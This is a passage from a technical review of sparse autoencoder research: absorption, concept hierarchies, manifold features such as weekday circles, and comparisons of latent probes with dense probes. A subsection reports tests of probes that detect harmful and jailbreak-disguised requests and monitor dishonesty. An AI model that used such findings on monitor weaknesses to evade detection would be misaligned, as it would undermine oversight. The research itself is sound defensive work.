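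Matching pursuit reconstructs this bird perfectly with either dictionary, so it separates parent from child only if training produces a column for the remainder. That column has an advantage when the strengths of parent and child vary independently, because a single bird column can reproduce only one ratio between them.

Strengths did vary in Costa and colleagues' artificial test, an adaptation of Bussmann and colleagues' tree. It had 11 parents, three of which had three children each, and the researchers controlled the cosine between siblings:

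| Design | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| ReLU and BatchTopK | Absorption at every level of sibling overlap |
| Matryoshka | Avoided absorption in some runs, but made siblings' columns point partly away from each other |
| Matching pursuit | Recovered the true dictionary at sibling cosines of 0 and 0.3, and only partly at 0.6 |

When siblings had a cosine similarity of 0.9, every design did badly. Matching pursuit separated parents from children but no longer captured the similarity between siblings. Some Matryoshka runs failed even when siblings were perpendicular, which makes the result a useful check on Bussmann and colleagues' toy experiment.

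On four image models, matching pursuit reconstructed activations better than the other designs with the same number of active latents. More steps can only reduce its error, whereas a TopK autoencoder can get worse when it uses more latents than it had in training. The matching pursuit dictionaries contained more overlap than standard ones, but the columns chosen for any one input overlapped less. When Costa and colleagues trained a matching pursuit autoencoder on images and captions together, more of its latents responded to both, which is some evidence that these latents represent concepts and not just the type of input. They did not measure absorption in a real model, and their one test on language used a very small model. They present the design as a way to study hierarchical structure, not as a generally better autoencoder.

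### Penalties on overlap

A simpler idea is to penalise overlapping columns directly. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains a TopK autoencoder with the loss

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖/‖h‖ + λ Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

where the sum covers every pair of different columns. In the first absorption experiment, the absorbed columns had a cosine of 0.71, so they would add 0.5λ to this loss, while the clean columns would add nothing. The penalty therefore discourages absorption in that case.

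The penalty would do much less about the "starts with S" latent that misses "short". By the earlier estimate, the cosine between that latent's column and the column of the latent for "short" is only about 0.07, so the pair adds only 0.005λ. Making λ large enough to matter there would penalize pairs like the one in the toy experiment a hundred times as much, including any whose directions really overlap in the model.

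OrtSAE is another autoencoder with a penalty on its decoder columns. *C²R* (2026) criticises it for applying its penalty uniformly, which can destroy rare features early in training. The C²R penalty acts on the latents' activations and adapts to them. Adding it to OrtSAE improved the results further, so the two methods are not redundant.

Muchane and colleagues also use an orthogonality penalty, but theirs compares each parent latent's encoder row with the other parents' decoder columns. This cannot detect absorption between two parents. With the encoder rows and columns from the proof that absorption lowers the loss, the two cross terms are

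(u − δv)·(v + δu) = δ − δ = 0 and v·u = 0

so the penalty is zero for every degree of absorption δ. Muchane and colleagues themselves doubt that the penalty makes concepts more separate, and report mainly that it keeps latents from falling out of use.

Some designs restrict which latents can be active together. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a latent can be active only when two simpler units are both active. On Gemma-2-2B, this restriction reduced first-letter absorption at L0 values from 8 to 64.

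### Six designs on the same images

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested all three designs in the same way to see whether their latents form hierarchies of meaning. They used photographs instead of text and took activations from CLIP, which learns to match images with captions; DINOv2, which learns from images alone; and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images.

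Besides a standard TopK autoencoder, they trained two Matryoshka autoencoders. One uses nested dictionaries, as Bussmann and colleagues do. The other uses nested sparsity, which means it must reconstruct each activation from its 64 strongest latents, its 128 strongest, and so on up to all of them. The other designs were the hierarchical autoencoder, matching pursuit, and a design that applies different sparsity penalties to separate groups of latents. Nearly all the dictionaries had 6,144 latents, and they kept the 64 strongest on each input.

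Only the hierarchical autoencoder states which latents are parents. For the others, Grandien and colleagues inferred a graph from 500,000 images (fewer for Gemma-4). They linked parent i to child j if

(total value of j on images where i also fires) / (total value of j on all images) ≥ 0.9

They then removed very small hierarchies, latents with hundreds of children, and links that merely repeated a longer path. For CLIP, averaged over three training runs, the graphs looked like this:

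| Design | Latents in the graph | Parents | Children per parent | Latents at the third level or deeper | Variance not explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 13.4 | 80 | 11.0% |
| Grouped sparsity | 974 | 168 | 15.8 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 17.0 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 4.5 | 1,147 | 11.2% |
| Hierarchical | 6,137 | 361 | 16.0 | 0 | 11.5% |
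| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 6.1% |

Most of the hierarchies had about two levels, with nested sparsity as the exception. The standard TopK autoencoder, which has no hierarchical training, had more latents in its graph than the nested dictionaries did.

Grandien and colleagues then scored each graph against requirements for a sensible hierarchy. With "animal" as the parent and "bird" as one of its children, the main ones are:

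| Requirement | How the score works |
|---|---|
| The child is more specific | Images that activate "bird" resemble each other more than images that activate "animal" |
| Siblings are similar | The strongest images for "bird" resemble those for "mammal" |
| The child implies the parent | "Animal" fires when "bird" does |
| The parent dominates | When both fire, "animal" has at least as high a value as "bird" |
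| The parent is usually refined | When "animal" fires, at least one of its children does too |
| Strengths agree | When a child fires, the value of "animal" rises with that of its strongest child |

None of these scores needs labels, because a separate calculation on the image encodings measures resemblance. The researchers checked the first two scores on ImageNet, a labelled image collection with a known hierarchy. The child category scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of the hierarchy's links.

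The TopK graph did well on specificity and sibling similarity, so an ordinary dictionary already contains latents that fit into a hierarchy. However, child latents seldom fired with their parents, and the activation strengths of the two were inconsistent. Both Matryoshka designs did better in this respect. But in nested dictionaries, children were hardly more specific than their parents, so less absorption did not by itself produce an ordering from general to specific.

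Nested sparsity had the best overall results. Its first and second levels differed clearly in specificity, but there was little difference below that. For about 1,700 latents, a sibling fired on more than half of the images on which either fired. Many of the deeper latents may therefore be near-duplicates rather than finer concepts.

In the hierarchical autoencoder, parents and children consistently fired together, as the architecture requires, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the images that most strongly activated one child had nothing obvious in common. This contrasts with the marriage and airport examples that Muchane and colleagues found in text. The audit's autoencoder was much smaller, with 361 parents instead of many thousands, and such broad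 parents may have no natural set of 16 children. Keeping one child for every active parent may also make a child fire when none is relevant.

Matching pursuit had by far the best reconstruction but no hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues attribute the empty graph to the subtraction step, since removing one column's contribution makes a similar column less likely to fire, as happened above when choosing the full bird column left nothing for "animal". They also tried linking latents by the similarity of their activations, which gave matching pursuit a graph of about 500 latents. In that graph, the parent fired in only 12% of the cases in which its child did, and the child was more specific in only 3% of links. The algorithm therefore succeeded on artificial trees but not on CLIP. On Gemma-4, two of three training runs each produced a single parent with its children, and the third produced nothing.

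### Parents that weaken as their children strengthen

Grandien and colleagues also describe a *soft* form of absorption, in which both latents fire but the parent fires more weakly as the child fires more strongly. This matches the partial absorption in Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, where the parent latent's value was roughly x − 0.78y, with x the parent's true strength and y the child's. If x stays at 1, the latent's value falls from 0.81 to 0.61 to 0.22 as y rises from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1. A test that checks only whether the parent latent fires would miss this problem, but researchers can no longer use the latent's value to measure how strongly the parent concept is present.

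In every design with a graph on CLIP, many parents' values fell as their children's rose, although each design's average correlation was positive. Matryoshka training reduces all-or-nothing absorption but remains susceptible to soft absorption. The hierarchical autoencoder is too, because it controls whether a parent fires but not how strongly. Grandien and colleagues suggest that the sparsity constraint may need rethinking, and that a less sparse dictionary with consistent parents could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

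However, a low correlation does not prove soft absorption. In Costa and colleagues' artificial tree, the strengths of parent and child were independent, so even a perfect dictionary would have a correlation of about zero. A negative correlation is stronger evidence, but it could also come from the image model rather than the dictionary. The test for dominance has a similar problem because, as Grandien and colleagues point out, a model may be more certain that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken.

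The method for building the graphs also misses the worst cases of absorption, because it links two latents only if the parent fires on at least 90% of the child's activity. If "bird" completely absorbed "animal", the two would have no link and would not affect the scores. The audit is therefore better evidence about soft absorption than about how often ordinary absorption occurs. The ranking of the designs changed little when the researchers varied the threshold or used the other way of linking latents.

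### Birds, chickens and angels

One of the hierarchies learned with nested sparsity on CLIP has a latent for birds at the top. Its children include latents for various kinds of bird, and the chicken latent has its own children for roosters, hens and eggs. Another child of the bird latent fires on angels, presumably because of their wings and feathers.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how the parent is labelled. Firing on angels is an error if the label is "bird", but not if it is "has feathered wings". The graph can't be used to choose between these labels, because it records only that one latent nearly always fires when another does. A child therefore need not be a kind of its parent, just as an egg is not a kind of chicken. A researcher who steered with the parent to get more birds might also get angels, and one who used it to detect birds would get false positives from angels in pictures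 of churches.

The grouping can also come from the model itself. A latent that Grandien and colleagues label "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look nothing alike, but CLIP learned from captions, and the word "pool" links them. An autoencoder that reproduced CLIP's representation perfectly would have to include this link, even though a hierarchy made by a zoologist or lexicographer would not.

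## Related concepts that form a continuous family

The designs for hierarchies all try to give each concept its own direction, which may be the wrong goal for some families of concepts. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If so, the vectors for Monday and Tuesday overlap because both are values of one concept, the position in the week, which occupies a plane instead of a line.

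### The days of the week as a circle

Suppose the seven days lie at equal intervals on a circle centred on the origin. Neighbouring days are then 360°/7 ≈ 51° apart, so their cosine is 0.62:

| Days apart | Cosine on a flat circle | Cosine with a shared component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.05 |

In the last column, every day's vector includes the same added component, which is perpendicular to the circle and as long as the circle's radius. Engels and colleagues found that the real shape resembles a cone whose radius depends on the position along an intensity direction, so actual cosines can differ from the ideal ones. The choice of comparison texts also matters, because contrasting Monday with the other days cancels the shared component.

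Removing the overlap would damage these vectors. On the flat circle, subtracting the Monday component from the Tuesday vector leaves a direction 90° from Monday. This direction has a cosine of 0.78 with Tuesday and 0.97 with Wednesday, so it represents Wednesday better than Tuesday. For animal and bird, the same operation left a remainder that had its own meaning.

Engels and colleagues found the circle without labels. They grouped the columns of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time. They expected a circle's columns to be in the same cluster, because a sparsity penalty favours many similar columns in a plane over two that must always be active together.

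They then tested whether each cluster formed a single multi-dimensional feature. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. Real data rarely meets either condition exactly, so they measured how close each cluster came. The clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century all ranked among the 28 least reducible.

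Models also use these circles in computation. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. The researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the day's name, moved the point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they moved the point to other places in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

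The plane from the clustered latents also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, moving the point within this plane put the new answer ahead of the original by 2.0 in log odds, compared with 2.6 for a circle fitted with labels. When the researchers used the same two circles in layer 6, the lead was 2.3 for the circle from the latents and about zero for the one fitted with labels. As a group, the latents had recovered a structure that carried over between layers better than the supervised one.

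### A few shared latents or many local ones

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) generalise from circles to *manifolds*, here meaning curves and surfaces with few dimensions. In their model, an activation is a sum of points, one from each manifold present. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

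A dictionary can represent the circle in more than one way. Latent values cannot be negative, so two columns can represent only the part of the plane between them. Three columns 120° apart can represent every point with at most two active latents. With seven columns, one for each day, a single active latent reconstructs each day exactly, so sparsity favours this dictionary.

Times between the days are harder to represent. If only one latent may fire, the average squared error over the whole circle is 6.4% with seven columns and 1.7% with 14. A growing dictionary can therefore keep reducing its error by subdividing one family instead of representing something new. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found a regime in a theoretical model where this causes autoencoders to learn far fewer features than they have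 latents. They could not determine whether real autoencoders are in this regime.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

| Arrangement | How latents represent the manifold | Which latents fire together | Active latents in the synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | A small fixed group spans it | The whole group | Intermediate |
| Shattering | Each latent covers its own patch | Almost none | Few |
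| Dilution | Many latents cover overlapping regions | Those for the same region | Many |

Compact capture provably follows from accurate reconstruction if the dictionary contains k columns that span the manifold's k-dimensional space and no two columns have a cosine of 1/(2k − 1) or more. The cosine limit is a form of the classical coherence bound. For a plane (k = 2) the limit is 1/3, which a dictionary with separate Monday and Tuesday columns already exceeds. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder instead of the trained one.

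The synthetic test used 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. Each input combined four of them. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and allowed between 3 and 25 to fire. Small fixed groups of latents reconstructed the manifolds best when about four latents were active. With fewer, the same latents represented unrelated manifolds, and with more, redundant latents fired at every point.

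The figure of four is puzzling because four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average, so full coordinates for all of them would usually take at least ten active latents. Firing patterns identified the groups most clearly at 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to that estimate.

For a real model, Bhalla and colleagues used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and autoencoders of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They wrote prompts that varied one quantity at a time, such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside", for temperatures, ages, years, colours and other families. The reconstructions preserved the geometry in every family, but on average this took many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, which they classify as dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the research, gives the example of two temperature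 latents that fire at opposite ends of the curve, one labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other for extreme heat.

Bhalla and colleagues use this result to reinterpret several complaints about sparse autoencoders. Training runs may produce different latents because many sets of latents can cover the same surface equally well. Steering with one latent may push an activation off the surface, and a label for one latent describes only part of it. To support the first explanation, they compared autoencoders of different designs. Individual latents matched poorly, but the coordinates they jointly gave to points on a particular manifold agreed closely.

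The evidence for the second explanation is less direct, because their steering moved activations between the averages for successive values, not along single latents. Curvature also cannot explain every failure, because absorption and hedging occur even in artificial data made entirely of straight directions.

### Finding the latents that belong together

If a concept is spread over many latents, researchers must find the group. Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each latent fires (s = 1) or not (s = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

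P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j fire together more often than the rest of the model explains, and negative if they exclude each other. Groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign are candidates for a manifold.

On nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, these couplings and the conditional probability of firing together both separated the families clearly, but cosine similarity between columns did not. Columns that span a surface can be perpendicular, and columns for distant patches can point in quite different directions. Engels and colleagues found their circles with cosines, however, so cosines can work where a family's columns are dense enough. Applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered families for temperature, colours and political bias,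 as well as an unexpected one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

### What each design assumes about a concept's shape

The encoder also limits which shapes an autoencoder can find. *Projecting Assumptions* derives these limits from the region where each latent can fire:

| Design | Where a latent fires | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
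| TopK | Where it outscores most other latents | Those that differ in angle and have equal dimension |
| SpADE | Near a learned point | Those that lie far apart |

The flat circle of days shows how ReLU and TopK autoencoders differ. A ReLU latent that points towards Monday and has a threshold of 0.8 fires on Monday, which scores 1, but not on Tuesday, which scores 0.62. If strengths vary, a Tuesday of strength 2 scores 1.24 and activates the Monday latent. In a TopK autoencoder with one active latent, the Tuesday latent would score 2 and be selected instead. A ReLU autoencoder can avoid the error on the cone that Engels and colleagues found, because its encoder can subtract the shared intensity.

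SpADE calculates the squared distance from the activation to each learned point and converts these distances into non-negative latent values that sum to 1. Distant points get a value of exactly zero, so the number of active latents can vary from input to input. SpADE therefore requires distance between concepts, but not flat boundaries or equal dimensions.

One experiment used clusters of points in two dimensions, some near the origin and others further out. A flat boundary can separate an outer cluster from the rest, but any flat boundary that includes an inner cluster also includes others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. SpADE reached 1 on both. TopK latents had fairly low average scores on both, although the best one isolated the outer cluster well. A researcher with only the ReLU dictionary could have concluded that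 the inner concept was not there.

A second experiment used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it could use more latents than the cluster had dimensions. This is a problem for language models if some concepts need one direction and others, such as days, need several.

These experiments used concepts that exclude each other, which suits SpADE because it makes weak assumptions about a concept's shape but a strong one about how concepts combine. Bhalla and colleagues prove that dictionaries of points cannot isolate the separate manifolds when an activation adds several together. A text about a cold Monday needs a point for that combination, so seven days and ten temperatures would take 70 points, whereas 17 directions could represent them. On Llama, SpADE explained about 62% of the variance, while most of the other autoencoders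 explained around 85%.

### Concepts that break up across an image

In image models, a concept can also be split between different parts of a picture. These models divide the picture into patches, and an ordinary autoencoder encodes each patch separately. One latent may detect grass in one part of a lawn and another latent in the next, leaving gaps in each latent's map of the lawn. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that shuffling the patches would leave the training loss unchanged, so training does not favour a latent that covers the whole lawn.

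Spatial-SAE splits each patch's latents into a smooth part and a remainder. One encoder predicts the smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone, and a second captures the remainder. In addition to the usual terms, the loss penalises differences between neighbours in the smooth part and similarities between them in the remainder, which is meant to contain edges and small objects.

The researchers tested this on artificial 16 × 16 grids with known concepts, using 300 settings for each of four designs. Spatial-SAE recovered concepts with a higher F1 than a standard autoencoder in every comparison using TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU, and in 85% of those using ReLU. At least some of this gain comes from the spatial terms in the loss rather than the two-part encoder, because adding those terms to an otherwise identical two-part model raised F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points. The researchers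 built the grids to be spatially smooth, although not by the exact rule in the loss.

They compared the best latent for each labelled category with a linear probe, using photographs processed by DINOv2. For TopK, the latents' F1 rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the probe's. Another score compares how similarly latents respond to patches within an object and to equally distant patches across its border. It rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Reconstruction became worse, mostly in fine detail.

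This fragmentation differs from dilution. The lawn has one concept at many places, while a temperature curve has many values of one concept. Grouping patches of grass therefore does not group related values such as Monday and Tuesday. In both cases, though, the usual loss does not reward treating related pieces as a unit.

### One continuous concept or several similar ones?

When overlapping concept directions span few dimensions, the concepts may form a continuous family. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes 150 probes, one for each possible number of characters so far in a line of text. Six dimensions captured 82% of the variance in the probes' weights, although 150 unrelated concepts could have needed nearly 150 dimensions. The probes overlap because they sample one curve. Low dimension alone does not establish that concepts form a continuous family, however, because a model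 could also represent distinct features in a small space.

A curve in a plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers usually plot the average activation for each value, and *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) warns that averages can lie along a curve when individual tokens do not. Word statistics can also produce such curves. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives an open loop for historical years from how often the years occur together in text.

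Firing patterns also cannot show whether a group of latents represents one continuous feature or several separate ones. Latents for different patches of one curve do not fire together, but neither do latents for different dog breeds, which Engels and colleagues count as separate features.

Values between the named ones are more informative. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday" and "very early on Tuesday", and the activations shifted along the circle towards the neighbouring day. But a mixture of separate Monday and Tuesday features would fall in nearly the same place. Bhalla and colleagues steered along the temperature curve and saw the model's words change smoothly from cold to hot, but their path ran through measured averages for the temperatures in between. A stricter test would be to fit the curve without the middle temperatures and check whether steering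 to the omitted range produces "warm". Separate features for cold and hot would more likely produce a mixture of those two words.

Widening the dictionary is another way to test whether similar columns represent a continuous family or distinct features. When 7, 14 and 28 columns are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours have cosines of 0.62, 0.90 and 0.97, so the columns for a continuous family should keep growing in number and similarity as the dictionary widens. For distinct features, Peng and colleagues expect clusters of similar columns to disappear with width, because their theory treats these columns as mixtures produced by dictionaries that are too small. For example, they found that a latent for "transform" in a dictionary of 4,096 resembled a blend of more specific latents in a dictionary of 131,072, including one for the Transformers films and one for electrical transformers. The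 test would suit temperature better than weekdays, because text rarely names anything between Monday and Tuesday, so a dictionary could stop at seven weekday columns.

A model may represent related concepts as a continuous family without using that family in its computation. GPT-2 represents days and months in circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* that Qwen2.5-7B compares numbers largely through linear representations, although it also has curved ones. For comparing numbers, a single direction would be the more useful description.

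By these tests, weekdays in Mistral are a strong case, because moving a point around the circle changes the answer as the angle predicts. Years are less clear, because many of the year latents that Bhalla and colleagues found each fire on years ending in a particular digit, while others indicate the decade. Digit and decade vary independently over a century, so the family might split into two genuine features by Engels and colleagues' definition.

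It is also unclear how common such families are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret and did not know whether more existed. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares single directions with blocks of directions, without choosing the concepts beforehand, by measuring how compactly each kind of dictionary describes the activations. In image models, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and the concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions.

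## Detecting a named concept with latents and with probes

One can try to detect a concept chosen in advance, such as a mention of a living room or a user's intent to harm, with an autoencoder's latents or with a probe trained directly on the activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that latents rarely helped, even in conditions chosen to favour them.

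### 113 yes-or-no questions

Each dataset labels texts with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. In the main experiments, the baseline probes used the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For the latent probes, the researchers passed this activation through a Gemma Scope autoencoder, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the yes and no examples, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those latents. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random yes example above a random no example (0.5 for guessing).

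Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Trying many autoencoders and reporting the one with the best test score would have made the latents look better than they were. The researchers first recorded the test AUC of the method selected from five baselines: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They then added latent probes to the options and repeated the selection. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, a latent probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding latent probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

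They had expected latents to help more when the data were poor:

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Effect of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without latent probes | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% yes examples | Toolkit with and without latent probes | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | Logistic regression against one latent probe | No meaningful gain |
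| Shifted data | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 datasets | Logistic regression against one latent probe | Often worse |

The last two rows compare single probes because validation data with wrong labels, or without the shift, would be a poor guide for choosing a method.

One of the shifted datasets shows how a latent can fail. A latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. It did not fire on the French phrase, so its label should have been "living room, in English".

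An earlier experiment at Anthropic had found a small advantage for latents on one dataset. It used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they adopted the same pooling, the share of datasets on which latent probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still saw only the last token. The researchers therefore gave them a way to combine tokens too:

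score = Σₜ αₜ(hₜ·v), with αₜ ∝ exp(hₜ·q)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, and q and v are learned vectors. q determines how much weight each token gets, and v is used to detect the concept. With these probes among the baselines, the latents' win rate fell to 8.7%. The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets for this comparison, but the three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so different results on a few datasets could change them noticeably.

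In the few-examples condition, both classes were small, but a monitor for rare misbehaviour would have few positive examples and plenty of negative ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this case on spam and dishonesty. With one to ten positive examples, training on all the negatives, rather than only as many as there were positives, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05. A shortage of positives is therefore a weaker reason to use latents than it might seem, because ordinary negatives supply some of the missing information.

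Newer autoencoders have not changed the result much. The designs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat other autoencoders on SAEBench's small set of detection tasks but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changes the training objective and finds no gain. It also groups the 113 tasks into 60 families of related concepts, so they provide fewer than 113 independent tests.

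### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more detailed test of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful text but asked only for something like its word count. The out-of-distribution test used datasets, jailbreaks and ways of making harmless prompts look harmful that were different from those in training.

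A dense linear probe, which uses the whole activation, had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on shifted data. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes using about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on shifted data. Finetuning the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of the gap to the dense probe.

The researchers also trained dense probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions. The table gives the loss in AUC compared with a probe on the original activations:

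| Autoencoder | Training data | New data of the same kind | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For Gemma Scope, the loss was about 27 times as large on shifted data as on new data of the same kind. Reconstruction evidently discards information relevant to harmful intent, but other cues can presumably compensate when the kind of data is familiar.

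Smith and colleagues expected the opposite result, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have fewer opportunities to learn accidental patterns. To explain the result, they suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, that the dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, or that it may represent accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones. This experiment and other negative results led the team to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

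The researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect decomposition into understandable latents might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection weakens the result as evidence about whether the autoencoder found the right concepts, but the dense probe is still the better detector.

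### What a higher score can hide

A probe's high score shows that a linear readout of the activations can predict the labels on data like the test set, but not which property the readout uses. In one of the 113 datasets, the label is whether a person or ChatGPT wrote the text. A latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. The logistic-regression probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when Kantamneni and colleagues ran it on other text.

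The labels can also be wrong, and a probe scored against them then scores higher for reproducing their errors. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent agreed with the vote considerably more often than the logistic-regression probe did.

Comparing examples that match on other properties can show whether a detector is confounded. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, did this for a model of particle-detector data. A latent that seemed to identify events with little noise had an AUC of 0.91, which fell to 0.79 after matching on brightness and other properties. It also separated bright events from dim ones when both were equally clean, so the researchers labelled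 it "bright and clean". In the same model, no single latent passed the researchers' tests for large reconstruction errors. A linear probe predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.925, but its score did not break the information down into nameable parts.

### A test with held-out combinations

A small experiment could expose this confusion. Suppose the target concept is "bird" and the companion concept is "outdoors". Every text is about an animal, so a general animal detector would fail. The training set contains only texts about birds outdoors, labelled yes, and other animals indoors, labelled no. The test set adds birds indoors, such as a parrot in a kitchen, and other animals outdoors, such as a deer in a wood.

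If each concept has strength 1 when present and 0 otherwise, and there is no noise, different detectors would have these AUCs (ties count as half):

| The detector responds to | Bird outdoors vs other animal indoors (as in training) | Bird indoors vs other animal outdoors | Bird indoors vs other animal indoors | Other animal outdoors vs indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
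| Outdoors only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both equally | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly bird, slightly outdoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only a bird that is outdoors | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All five detectors are perfect on the training combinations. A detector that learned the wrong concept scores 0 on the second comparison, which is worse than guessing. The last comparison is necessary because a slightly mixed detector passes all the others. Because real activations are noisy, slight mixing would give a value a little above 0.5 on this last comparison, and the test would need enough examples to detect the difference.

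With these training data, the difference in means is the sum of the bird and outdoors directions. If those directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the difference in means responds equally to both and scores 0.5 on the second comparison. A logistic-regression probe would do the same if the noise were equal in all directions.

The autoencoder has an advantage here, because birds and outdoor scenes appear separately in its training text and it may have a latent for each. But the two latents would rank equally on the labelled data, so a person would have to choose between them by reading their descriptions. Marks considers this use of human understanding a fairer test of interpretability than limiting the number of latents. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar by having a language model rank eight latents by relevance. Keeping only the top one raised the AUC on shifted data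 by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 on another task, far less than the shift had lowered it. For a fair comparison, the probe should get equivalent help, such as a few labelled examples of the missing combinations, kept separate from the test set.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to test linear probes and autoencoders on combinations of concepts held out from training. The training inputs combined the first concept with the second and the second with the third, and the test inputs combined the first with the third. Both methods generalised poorly. Probes struggle partly because linear readouts need many dimensions. They estimate that reading a million concepts, with 100 active at a time, would take about 20,000 dimensions with linear readouts but about 920 with a nonlinear search for the sparsest explanation.

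Such a search, run on each input with the true dictionary, recovered the concepts almost perfectly. Using the autoencoder's dictionary instead did not close the gap, so the main fault was in the learned directions rather than the encoder. On real activations, the search with a separately learned dictionary beat TopK autoencoders on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B and, for the small model Pythia-70M, beat probes on raw activations. This is the clearest sign in the 2026 results that better sparse methods could narrow the gap, although the researchers could not yet learn good dictionaries for large numbers of concepts.

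### Recovery on a task with known variables

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared autoencoders with a dictionary built from labels, on a task that earlier research had explained. GPT-2 Small should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The three variables that matter are the name the model should produce, the repeated name, and which of the two came first.

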